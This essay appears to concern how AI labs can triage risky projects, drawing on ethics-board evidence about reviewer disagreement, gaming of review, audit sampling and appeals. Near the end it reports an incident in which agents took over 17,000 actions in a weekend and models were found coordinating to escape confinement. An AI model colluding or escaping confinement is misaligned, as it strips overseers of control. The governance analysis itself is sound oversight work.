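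Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) used kappa on a better-designed sample than those in most of the comparisons above. They selected 18 applications, each reviewed independently by three UK committees. The committees' decisions were consistent for 11 applications and differed for seven. Kappa was 0.286, which the researchers called "slight" agreement. With so few applications, the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.73, so the true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good.

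A lab would have the same difficulty with a small sample. A common approximation for kappa's standard error is

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n) / (1 − chance agreement)

where n is the number of projects. For the two reviewers above it comes to 0.125, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62. With 400 projects, it would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.50.

Even a precise kappa doesn't measure accuracy. If both reviewers overlook an agent's internet access, they will agree on the wrong classification.

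### Why boards disagree

Klitzman, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, looked for the causes by interviewing 46 chairs, administrators and members of US boards. In *The Myth of Community Differences as the Cause of Variations Among IRBs* (2011), he reports that they tended to defend the differences as reflections of local community values, but he concluded that institutions and personalities often mattered more. For example, a board that has been through an audit or a scandal may stay more cautious for years than a similar board in the same city that has had neither.

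Fear of blame also pushes reviewers toward heavier review. Patel and colleagues recount that the Johns Hopkins board exempted a project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals. After the results appeared, OHRP, the federal office that oversees the boards, decided that the project should have had full approval and patients' consent. Any board that followed the case would have had a reason to choose the heavier level next time, even for a less risky project.

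Boards also judge the same risk differently. Some worry that medical students cannot freely refuse to take part in a study at their own school, or that it will take time from their coursework. When Sarpel and colleagues ran focus groups with 35 students after their trial, the students reported no pressure to join and considered the risk low. One, asked about being vulnerable, replied, "What's going to hurt me?" The students had volunteered for the focus groups, so their views aren't conclusive. But the boards that required more review evidently gave weight to a possible harm that others thought negligible.

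Reviewers sometimes disagree about what their job is. Goldman and Katz had assumed that boards were responsible for judging a study's scientific design, but the chair of one board in the 1982 experiment objected that this was not part of a board's job. The UK committees have had the same argument for years. Official guidance tells them not to carry out additional scientific review. In *Reviewing code consistency is important*, Trace and Kolstoe point out that committees often do it anyway, and defend the practice because a badly designed study can put people at risk without producing useful results. Two committees that disagree about whether to review scientific design will raise different objections to the same protocol.

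Robertson suspects two causes that are more mundane. First, the Common Rule leaves gaps, so boards have to write many local policies, and they have no model set to start from. On one question he studied, some universities prohibited what others required. Second, the staff who first decide whether a project is exempt come from very different backgrounds, including nursing, law and the ministry. He knew of no research that had established why the decisions vary.

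The boards may not have had the same information. In Larson's study, the hospitals' application forms ranged from one to 31 pages. A reviewer with a one-page form has to guess at facts that a longer form would supply, and cautious reviewers will guess differently from trusting ones.

Marjorie Speers, who headed the main US accreditation body for research protection programs, told Relias Media that some variation between institutions is necessary because they serve different patients. But she thought better knowledge of the regulations could reduce disagreement about exempt and expedited review. In *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren (2025) also accept that committees may reasonably disagree, but argue that researchers need some predictability, especially where a statute governs the decision.

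This defense is stronger for the decision to approve a study than for its triage. Thoughtful people can disagree about whether a study's benefits justify its risks, but it is much harder to justify giving the same anonymous questionnaire a five-minute check in one place and a committee meeting in another. The defense is even weaker within a single AI lab, because the review teams serve the same company and a mistake by any of them could hurt the same outsiders.

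### Shared test cases

The most direct way to find disagreements is to give several reviewers the same case. The UK's Health Research Authority has done this since before 2016 in its Shared Ethical Debate exercises. With the researchers' permission, it sends a real, previously reviewed application to around twenty committees. Each committee discusses the study at an ordinary meeting and returns its minutes. Analysts compare the decisions and the issues raised, send the results to the committees, and use them to plan training.

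Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analyzed two of these exercises. In the first, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers before deciding, and six gave an unfavorable one. In the other, 20 committees reviewed a study of boxes designed to let newborns sleep safely beside their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavorable one. It was not clear from the minutes why some committees rejected the herbal trial when others with similar concerns did not.

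The researchers also measured how much the themes raised by different committees overlapped. They called a theme a "top theme" if about half or more of the committees mentioned it, then scored each committee by the share of its themes that were top themes. One committee raised 35 themes about the herbal trial, of which only five were top themes, for a score of 0.14. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal trial and 0.35 for the sleep boxes, so most of the themes a committee raised were typically not raised by most of the others.

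The score has a weakness as a target. A committee that mentioned only one obvious issue would score a perfect 1, and a committee could score lower for being the only one to notice a real danger.

A third case shows which disagreements more information can resolve. Researchers planning a trial of feeding practices for premature babies who receive blood transfusions submitted it to 12 UK committees without telling them that their decisions would be compared. Unlike in the official exercises, the committees could question the researchers. One approved the trial immediately, one rejected it, and ten asked for written responses. Eight of those ten approved it after reading the responses. All three committees that rejected the trial objected to enrolling babies by default, with parents able to opt out. Two of them considered this wrong for any randomized trial, so no additional fact about this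 one would have changed their view. To settle the disagreement, someone with authority over all the committees would have had to decide whether opt-out consent is acceptable.

In a similar, more recent exercise in Australia, McWhirter and Eckstein (*Data Sharing for Secondary Research in Australia*) invited 188 ethics bodies to consider a request to reuse data from a trial on very premature infants. In one version of the case, the parents had given broad consent to future research. In the other, the consent form did not mention it. Only 18 deliberations came back, so the results may not be typical, but the bodies that replied reached opposite conclusions from the same material. One stated that privacy law did not apply because the data no longer identified anyone, while another thought the details could easily identify a family. One found waiving consent well justified, and another found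 no valid reasons for it. Another had its own rule against sharing data outside the original department.

It is less certain whether these exercises reduce disagreement. In their later commentary, Trace and Kolstoe report that more than twenty UK exercises had taken place and that committees' decisions had become more consistent over time, though their reasons still varied widely. No comparable committees went without the exercises, so the improvement could have come from the exercises or from the common procedures, templates and training that the Health Research Authority was introducing in the same period. Committees also knew when they were taking part, and some responded by raising far more issues than usual, while others said surprisingly little.

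### Decision charts, templates and precedent files

A decision chart breaks a classification into questions with short answers, such as whether a study uses identifiable data. It should help most with disagreements about procedure, because two reviewers who follow it at least consider the same questions in the same order. It can't help if a question is ambiguous. A chart that asked whether a study involved "more than minimal risk" would do little to reduce disagreement among the 31 boards in the genetic study.

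Reviewers also have to use the chart. In five of the UK exercises, according to the reports, committees made no explicit reference to official guidance, although guidance on those topics existed. Similarly, the minutes template standardized the minutes more than the discussion. Committees would record that an area raised no issues and then list an issue from that area among their reasons for the decision.

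Standard application materials may reduce these differences more. Patel's team gave each of its 14 hospitals a kit with a completed sample application, consent form and protocol, based on the version that the coordinating university's board had approved. Twelve hospitals ended up with expedited approval, and none asked for revisions to the protocol or consent form. The researchers credit the kit, but they had no comparison group, and the study was low-risk and anonymous, so the boards might have agreed anyway.

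A precedent file records how reviewers decided earlier cases and why. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that ethics boards keep one so that decisions stay consistent when members change. The group that advises on the use of confidential medical records in England and Wales has adopted this practice. The file can help reviewers apply a vague term, since a reviewer who can't define "public interest" may still see that a new study closely resembles one that was approved.

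Precedents can also preserve mistakes. If the first reviewer wrongly puts a type of project on the light track, later reviewers will copy the decision, and the lab will see high consistency even though the decisions are wrong. The same recommendation therefore includes checking whether the recorded judgments were justified. Each entry in a lab's records should list the facts that decided the case, such as "no network access", so that reviewers can tell when a new project differs in a way that matters.

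### One board for many sites

Sending a multi-site study to a single board eliminates disagreement between boards because only one gives an opinion. The US National Institutes of Health adopted this approach in a 2016 policy, and since January 2020 the Common Rule has required it for most federally funded research conducted at more than one US institution. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* gives as reasons that separate reviews are slow and costly and often contradict one another, and that some findings suggest they may make a study less likely to meet ethical standards.

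Institutions do not readily give up their own review. Patel's team encouraged all 14 hospitals to accept the coordinating university's approval, and only one agreed. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* lists choosing the single board and getting the other institutions to consent to it among the difficulties of the US policy. In the survey in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site, but no alternative had the support of more than about a third of either group. Regional or national committees had the support of 22% of researchers and 16% of committee members.

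The European brain injury study suggests that a central board saves little time if local boards repeat its work. The median time to approval was 98 days in countries where one approval covered every center, 104 where the other centers mainly checked that the study was feasible locally, and 189 where they had to carry out an extensive review of their own. Centers with a purely local system were fastest, at 50 days. The countries had different laws and only a few centers each, so the structure of review may not explain the whole difference.

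Central review has a drawback that the time figures don't measure. When 43 boards examine a study, one may notice a danger that another overlooked, and can warn the research team. If a single central board overlooks the danger, the study goes ahead at every site. A single board also has no other board to disagree with, so consistency is not evidence that it reviews well.

### Language models as classifiers

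A language model could read each project description and propose a level of review. It would apply the same instructions to every description, and fatigue or the memory of last year's audit would not affect its proposals. A lab could also run it on hundreds of old projects in an afternoon, which would be impractical for a committee.

The easiest way to test such a model is to compare its output with past decisions, but those decisions include reviewers' mistakes. A model trained on decisions from the 43 Veterans Affairs boards would learn to send a study designed for expedited review to the full board, and it would score well for doing so. A better test would compare the model's output with the classifications of a panel that examined each test project in depth, without seeing how the original reviewer had classified it.

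Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. In the earlier example of 200 projects, a model that put everything on the light track would be right 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and it would miss all ten dangerous projects. The lab should instead ask for the model's sensitivity and specificity, tested on enough dangerous cases to estimate sensitivity reliably. Even if a model caught all 10 dangerous cases in a test, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

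The lab needs to test consistency separately, which it can do by submitting the same project in several wordings and counting how often the classification changes. For example, one version could mention the agent's internet access in the first sentence and another in a footnote. The lab should repeat the test whenever it replaces the model, because an upgrade could move the cutoff without anyone deciding that it should.

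The model can classify a project only from the information on the form. If a team forgets to mention that its sandbox shares a service with the rest of the company, the model will still get the answer wrong even if it reads the form perfectly. Checking the form against access logs would catch this omission, and ordinary software can do much of that checking. Until a lab has good test results for the model, it can limit the harm from mistakes by letting the model escalate projects but not move them to the light track.

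### Applying the remedies in a lab with several review teams

A lab has a large advantage over ethics boards because it writes its own rule. When a shared test case exposes an ambiguity, a lab can change its definition the same week, while a board must keep applying the Common Rule as worded. Suppose three teams classify an agent that has no direct internet connection but can download software through an internal service. Two say it cannot reach the internet, and one says it can. The lab could settle this by defining internet access to include any route through another service. It would then add the case to the precedent file and check whether earlier projects used the same route.

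Such an exercise need not take much time, because reviewers only classify the projects. If five reviewers each spend 20 minutes per project on 20 old projects, the total is about 33 hours. Twenty projects are too few to measure kappa precisely, but they are enough to find out which questions on the form cause trouble. Reviewers should record both the level they chose and the trigger they relied on, since the UK committees often agreed on a decision for different reasons. Mixing the test projects into the normal queue would keep committees from behaving differently because they know about the test.

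The fix for a disagreement depends on its cause. If the reviewers assumed different facts, the form needs another question. If they read a term differently, the rule needs a definition. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, as the three committees did about opt-out consent, more training is unlikely to help. Someone with authority over all the teams has to choose one answer. A team should be able to depart from the common rule when its systems really are different, but it should have to write down the reason. Robertson similarly suggests giving ethics boards a default policy that a board can depart from only by a deliberate decision.

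When several teams use the same workload, one of them can do the main review for all. The others would check only what differs in their own setup, such as which files the agent can open. The European figures are a reason not to let each team start from scratch.

The lab could also use the disagreement that remains by having two reviewers classify every project separately and escalating any project that either reviewer flags. If each is as accurate as the narrow rule in the earlier example, one reviewer catches 70% of dangerous projects and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) and wrongly escalate about 10%. Out of 200 projects, they would send roughly 28 to intensive review, including nine dangerous ones, while the broad rule needed 47 reviews to catch the same number.

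In practice, two reviewers' mistakes are not independent, because both use the same form and have probably had the same training. If they always missed the same projects, the second reviewer would add nothing. The lab can make their mistakes more independent by choosing people with different expertise, such as a security engineer and a biologist, and by hiding each one's answer from the other until both have finished.

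## How projects end up in the light track wrongly, and how to catch them

Even if every reviewer applied the triage rule the same way, some dangerous projects would still reach the light track, because reviewers rely on what applicants tell them. The coding agent, for example, has no direct internet connection but can download software through an internal service. An engineer who doesn't know about the service might make an honest error and write on the form that the agent can't reach the internet. An engineer who does know about it, but has a launch on Friday, might adopt the convenient interpretation that a download service isn't really internet access, and may well believe it. If the lab's definition plainly covers such services and the engineer writes "no" anyway, that is deliberate gaming.

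The reviewer receives the same form whether a team misclassified its project by mistake or gamed the rules. A researcher who reclassifies old projects can count how many were at the wrong level, but usually can't tell why. The evidence from ethics boards therefore gives a rough rate of misclassification, much of it probably honest, but no rate of gaming. Gaming is visible only in a few public cases, and even in those the intent is usually unclear.

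### Exempt studies that needed a review

The best measurement comes from *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020). It used OHRP's decision charts to work out the correct level of review for 313 protocols that US boards had already cleared.

| Level the board used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
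| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols (16.7%) needed review. Six should have had expedited review, and four should have gone to the full board, two levels above exemption. The other five disagreements presumably involved projects that did not count as research on people, since that is the only result on the charts lighter than an exemption.

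Hall and colleagues' sample of sixty protocols is small. If it was typical, the 95% confidence interval for the share that needed some review runs from about 8% to 29%, and for the share that needed the full board from about 2% to 16%. Checking a study against the charts also shows only whether it was at the level the regulations require, so some of the ten may have been harmless, and some correctly exempted studies may have been harmful.

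Part of the pattern follows from the system's design. The full board is the highest level of review, so a study that went there can't have been assigned too low a level. Such mistakes can happen only at the lighter levels, so a lab that wants to find them should spend its checking time there.

Ordinary compliance audits can miss this problem almost completely. In 43,301 protocol audits at 107 Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2010 and 2021, compliance officers found four studies that had run without a required approval, and none after 2012 (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023, *Protecting human subjects participating in research*). But Tsan and Puglisi acknowledge that research that needs approval may also run as exempt, "intentionally or un-intentionally", so they recommend periodic checks of exempt protocols. The department had 960 exempt protocols in 2016, and 160 of them would have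 needed review at the rate Hall and colleagues found. A lab could likewise report truthfully that no project had skipped triage even if a sixth of its light-track projects did not belong there.

The exempt level matters more now because it has grown from 6.1% of the department's active protocols in 2016 to 21.9%, or 3,170 protocols, in 2024 (Tsan 2025, *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*). At the same error rate, about 530 of these would be at the wrong level, though the rate may have changed since the Common Rule was revised in 2018.

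*An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined the policies of the top 50 US research institutions and documented "over-compliance", with many institutions putting exempt studies through the same process as non-exempt ones. These institutions can still misclassify studies if their staff spend most of their time on the paperwork for every exempt project and little on checking whether the exemption fits.

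### Relabelling and splitting

A team can avoid review by giving its project a label that the triage rule doesn't cover. In hospitals, this is easy to do and hard to prove because the boundary between research and quality improvement is blurred. An accurate label can also happen to keep a whole field's projects from being reviewed.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel to test whether its maintainers would notice. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that they used false identities. The computer science project was also an experiment on the maintainers, who had not agreed to take part. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* explains that ethics boards generally do not review computer science experiments.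 The project's supervisor, Kangjie Lu, approached the university's board only afterwards.

The maintainers had to deal with the consequences. In April 2021 one of them banned contributions from the university, and the Linux advisory board then had to re-review 435 code contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The university apologized for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). None of this shows that Lu chose the label to escape review, since the field's normal practice was enough to explain the choice. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it tested whether an agent can trick staff into approving bad code and treated the test as ordinary security engineering.

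A team can avoid any trigger based on size or duration by splitting its project into smaller parts. Suppose a lab requires intensive review for agents that work unsupervised for more than eight hours. A team that wants a 24-hour run could submit four six-hour runs, each starting from the files that the last one saved. None would meet the trigger, but the agent could do everything it could have done in one run.

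Documented cases of deliberate splitting are hard to find, perhaps because each part looks complete on its own. Splitting a project for honest reasons can also leave part of it unreviewed. When Chaney's depression project went to a board in four parts, the board did not review the decision-support software, although clinicians would use it to treat patients.

### Narrow descriptions and lenient reviewers

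In 2014, Facebook and two academics published an experiment in which the company had changed how many positive and negative posts people saw. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes the two main objections, that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had reviewed the study's ethics.

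Cornell University's review board decided that it did not need to review the Facebook study. According to the university's statement, quoted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook conducted the research independently, Cornell's Professor Hancock had access only to results, and the academics' work was limited to initial discussions, analysis and help with the paper. But *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Schroeder, 2016) points out that, according to the published paper, the university researchers designed the study and then gave it to Facebook to carry out.

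The board's decision may still have been correct under the Common Rule, and there is no evidence that anyone meant to mislead it. Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule, as the journal noted in an expression of concern that Retraction Watch reprinted. So each institution's part fell outside the rule on its own, and nobody reviewed the whole project. A lab would create the same gap if a contractor ran the agent and the lab's form covered only its own staff's work. The form should describe the entire project, including the partners' work.

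Teams can also look for a lenient reviewer. In a 2009 test by the US Government Accountability Office, two ethics boards rejected an invented study of a surgical gel as too risky, and a third approved it. The test showed that a lenient board existed, but not that real researchers look for one. The Food and Drug Administration considered making researchers disclose earlier boards' decisions, but dropped the idea in 2006 because the agency had too little evidence of a problem.

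The disagreement between boards shows how much a team could gain by approaching several. Seven of the 31 boards in McWilliams's genetic study expedited their review, so a team that approached one board at random would have had a 23% chance of the lighter route. A team that approached three at random and kept the mildest answer would have had a 55% chance.

At an AI lab, a language model that classifies project descriptions would be the easiest reviewer to resubmit to until it gives the answer a team wants. Suppose the model correctly escalates a project, but each rewording of the description has an independent 10% chance of moving it to the light track. If the team tries five rewordings, there is a 41% chance that at least one will move the project. The team might do this innocently, thinking it was only making the description clearer. The lab should keep every version and apply the strictest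 classification until a person has reviewed it.

### Starting before approval

The simplest route is for a team to start work without seeking review. Tsan and Puglisi describe an investigator at Southern Illinois University who, in 2016, injected himself and at least 17 other people with a live herpes vaccine he had developed. He did not have ethics board approval, had not applied to the Food and Drug Administration, and had not obtained the participants' informed consent.

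Institutional review boards cannot review a medical study retrospectively, so investigators who failed to get proper oversight can't publish the results in a peer-reviewed journal or use the data in a regulatory submission, as *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* explains. This penalty doesn't always apply. The Facebook experiment took place before anyone consulted a board, according to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, but a leading journal still published it. At an AI lab, the penalty hardly exists, because the lab still has the better model that a team trained without permission.

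The closest case from the AI industry is a test of GPT-4 in India. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have used Microsoft's Bing chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023, after an unsettling conversation with a newspaper columnist. The Indian outlet Madhyamam, summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that the Indian test used GPT-4 and bypassed a joint board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review systems before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

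Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology behind the chatbot before releasing it, according to Semafor. Even if it did, its own review couldn't replace the joint board's, which existed so that a company eager to launch would not be the only judge. Microsoft apparently went ahead in India without the board's approval. Whatever the agreement between the companies required, evidently no technical control made the deployment wait for that approval.

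### Letting teams classify their own projects

OHRP has long recommended against letting investigators decide alone whether their research is exempt. AAHRPP, the main US accreditation body for research protection programs, goes further. Its *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* (2025) requires written policies that keep researchers, and others who might have a conflict of interest, from making these decisions. Purdue University's *Exemption Determinations* (2020) bars investigators from deciding "entirely independently", but lets the university have its ethics board write a procedure for them to follow.

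A large trial tested that compromise. In 2014 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal money, began piloting an online form based on OHRP's charts. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* describes the hope that investigators would make their own exempt determinations, freeing boards' resources for other applications. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports the results. Investigators at 10 universities entered 542 cases, and their universities' boards independently classified the same cases. The form took less than 15 minutes on average.

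It gave a final answer in only 264 of the 542 cases, and it agreed with the board in 81% of those 264. It flagged roughly 30% of all cases for features such as child participants or an instructor studying their own students, and another 120 cases because investigators seemed to have trouble with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

The Association for Psychological Science suggests that the true agreement might be as high as 94%. That figure sets aside at least 10 disagreements in which the university was stricter than the rules require, which seems fair. It also sets aside up to 23 in which the investigator misunderstood the exempt categories, but those are the errors to expect when people classify their own work. If those 23 count as errors, agreement is about 85%. The pilot also provides little evidence about gaming, because the board reviewed every case anyway and an investigator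 had little to gain from a convenient answer.

Most importantly, the form failed to screen adequately for sensitive information, such as drug use or crimes, in studies that could identify participants. Its designers added questions about this and limited the form to a few common types of research. They also moved the disqualifying questions to the start, so investigators could find out in under four minutes if their project was ineligible. A lab could likewise ask about internet access and removed safeguards first.

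Iowa State University now uses a form of this kind. According to its *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) guidance, the form accepts only low-risk projects without outside funding, vulnerable participants or conflicts of interest. The investigator and the department chair sign it. The investigator must then describe the study in writing. The university checks this description against the earlier answers and revokes the exemption if they conflict.

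This check is clever because a person who misread a multiple-choice question will often reveal the mistake when describing the project freely. But the university issues the exemption as soon as it receives the description, so a study can begin before anyone has compared the description with the answers. A survey can usually be stopped at that point without much damage, but an agent with internet access might already have done harm, so a lab should make the comparison before the project starts. Iowa State calls the check temporary and plans to reduce or end it once the form has proved accurate.

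### Meta's automated reviews and the EU's self-exemption

Meta has applied self-classification on a much larger scale. Until 2025, people carried out almost all of its reviews of whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread harmful content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) draws on internal documents to describe a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team fills in a questionnaire and, in most cases, gets an instant decision from an AI system that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default. It still happens for some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team decides whether to ask for it.

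Meta said in its defense that it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audits the automated decisions. In October 2025, when its chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, announced cuts to the risk team, he told staff that the change had brought "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" (The Week, *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, 2025). He said technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025).

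Parts of this defense are reasonable. Human reviewers are inconsistent, and with a fixed questionnaire everyone at least answers the same questions. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated effort, as long as people check it. But the documents also show that Meta was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Allyn and Bond also report that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told them that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not "primarily evaluated on" privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

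Krieger's objection is mainly that teams may interpret the rules in whatever way suits them. A team with a deadline has to decide whether its own project involves a new risk, and saying yes means a slower review. Meta's audits are the right response, but their value depends on how many decisions auditors check and how often they find mistakes. Meta included neither figure in the defense it gave Allyn and Bond.

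The EU's AI Act also relies on self-classification. It lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 6, as adopted in 2024, a provider may declare that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption. The 2024 text requires the provider to document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, register the system, and show authorities the documentation if they ask.

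No authority has to agree with the provider's classification before the provider starts selling. An authority that suspects a mistake can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine if it ignores the order, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The law thus treats deliberate misclassification more harshly than honest error, but an authority would have to establish what the provider intended, which will be hard if the provider has a plausible written argument.

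### Defenses and their limits

A lab can prevent many wrong classifications by having someone other than the proposer apply the rule. The proposer's interest can still affect the project description, and a reviewer who reads that an agent has no internet access will usually believe it. The lab should therefore fill in as many answers as it can from its own systems, such as which network routes the agent's account can use. The person applying the rule must also have no stake in the outcome, which rules out an engineer from the next team whose bonus depends on the same launch.

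To catch splitting, the lab could treat submissions as one project if they use the same model for the same task and share saved files, or if they come from one team within 90 days. The triggers would then apply to the total, so four linked six-hour runs would count as 24 hours. If the lab groups too broadly, a busy team's routine work will add up to an intensive review every month. A team could also evade the rule by passing half the work to colleagues elsewhere in the company, and only shared files or infrastructure would reveal the link.

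Signed statements help most if they make specific factual claims that the lab can check against its logs, such as "The agent cannot reach the internet by any route, including internal download services." Someone who signs "This project is low-risk" can defend that opinion later whatever happens. Specific wording also makes clear what counts as internet access, which helps prevent honest errors and leaves less room for convenient interpretations. The lab should ask for a signature from whoever configured the agent's access, rather than from a manager who has never seen the configuration, because a signature doesn't help if the signer doesn't know the facts.

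To keep teams from shopping for lenient reviewers, the lab can assign reviewers at random and show them all earlier decisions on the project. To prevent early starts, it can withhold computing time or tool access until an authorized person has classified the project. This will not stop a team that already has access, or a partner company that has its own copy of the model. Colleagues may notice problems that don't appear in the logs, but they need a safe way to report them.

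### How many light-track decisions to audit

These defenses will miss some projects, so the lab also needs to check a random sample of its light-track decisions. An auditor classifies each sampled project again, using access logs as well as the form, without seeing the original decision.

If a share p of light-track projects is misclassified, a random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p. The chance that n checks find at least one misclassified project is

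1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% misclassified, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%. The number of checks rises quickly as errors become rarer.

| Share of light-track projects misclassified | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 16.7% (the rate for exempt protocols in Hall and colleagues' study) | 17 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all n checks in an audit come back clean, then by the same formula the lab can be 95% confident that the true rate, p, is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the chance of n clean checks, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and this falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Sixty clean checks put the rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%. Ten clean checks offer little reassurance, because at the same confidence level the rate could still be as high as 26%.

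The number of checks needed to audit a large light track barely depends on how many projects are in it. Fifty-nine checks are about as informative for 10,000 decisions as for 1,000, so a company that automates most of its reviews can't use their volume as a reason not to audit them. If each check takes three hours, 59 take 177 hours, or a little over four weeks for one person. Intensive reviews of all 59 projects at $100,000 each would cost $5.9 million, so the company should reserve them for projects the checks show were misclassified.

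The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every misclassified project. If 5% of projects are misclassified and the auditor recognizes only 70% of those, the audit would need 85 checks instead of 59. After 60 clean checks, the lab could conclude only that the true rate is below about 7%. A lab can estimate the share its auditor recognizes by planting some projects whose correct classification it already knows.

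The sample also has to be random. If auditors choose projects that look suspicious, they'll probably find more mistakes per hour, but they can't use the result to estimate the error rate for the whole light track. A lab can do both kinds of audit as long as it reports them separately. When either kind finds a mistake, the lab should search its register for other projects with the same feature, because if one engineer misunderstood a question about download services, others probably did too.

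Random audits are much worse at catching a particular dangerous project. In the earlier example of 200 projects, the broad rule left 153 on the light track, one of them dangerous. An audit of 59 would include that project only 39% of the time, and the lab would have to check 146 of the 153 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A lab can use audits to learn whether a large share of its light-track projects are there wrongly, but for rare and severe dangers it has to rely on hard triggers and on monitoring while the projects run.

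Whether audits deter gaming depends partly on how long projects wait for intensive review. Suppose the lab audits 10% of light-track projects, and a team that cares only about delay is considering a false answer. Under the overloaded broad rule, an honest answer delays the team by about 16 weeks. A false answer causes no delay nine times out of ten, so to make honesty the faster choice, the lab would have to delay a team it caught by more than 160 weeks, which no lab would do. With a second review panel, the wait was about two days, so a delay of just over 20 days would be enough.

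## Who decides, and how decisions are appealed or overruled

Suppose an auditor finds that a coding agent on the light track can reach the internet through a download service, and moves the project to intensive review. The team objects that the service is harmless and the launch is on Friday. Without a rule for settling this, the dispute will tend to go to whichever senior person cares most about it, who may well be the executive who promised the launch.

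The lab has to decide who classifies a project, which determines how closely reviewers examine it; who approves it before it starts, perhaps with conditions; who can stop it once it is running; and who, if anyone, can overrule these decisions. One person could hold all four powers, but they have different requirements. Classification requires reading the rule consistently, while approval requires judging whether the benefits justify the risk. At least one person who can stop the project needs to be reachable at all times, because an agent could misbehave overnight or on a weekend.

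During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a group that campaigns on OpenAI's nonprofit obligations, lists decisions the company's employees made: how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating to escape confinement, and how soon to resume. If a lab assigns only the power to approve launches, whoever is on duty makes decisions like these.

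A team can appeal a classification to get less scrutiny, and a reviewer or other employee can object to get more. Using the earlier example's figures, wrongly granting an objection wastes a $100,000 review, while wrongly granting an appeal for a dangerous project gives up a review that would have prevented $10 million of harm. The team also has a deadline and a bonus to motivate its appeal, while an objector usually gains nothing and may annoy colleagues.

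### How ethics boards divide the powers

In the United States, only the full board can reject a study, so an expedited reviewer who thinks a study should not go ahead has to send it there. One reviewer can therefore escalate a study, but a lone dissenter on the full board can't block it.

A board that rejects a study must give the investigator its reasons in writing and a chance to respond, in person or in writing. It can also suspend or end its approval of a study that breaks the board's conditions or has been associated with unexpected serious harm. It must then promptly report the decision and its reasons to the investigator, the institution's officials and the government agency.

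University and hospital officials can block a study that the board has approved, for example because it would cost too much, but they can't approve one it has refused. A dean who wants a large grant therefore can't just order a study to start, although the institution still chooses the board's members and pays its staff.

The Common Rule does not require institutions to let investigators appeal a review board's decision to another body. An investigator can respond to the board's reasons, revise the study and resubmit it, but the same board decides. In the United Kingdom, a researcher who receives an unfavorable opinion can submit a revised application or ask a different committee to consider the original. Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement entitles researchers to a prompt reconsideration by the board that refused them. If that fails, they can appeal to a separate committee that includes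 no members of the original board and whose decision is final.

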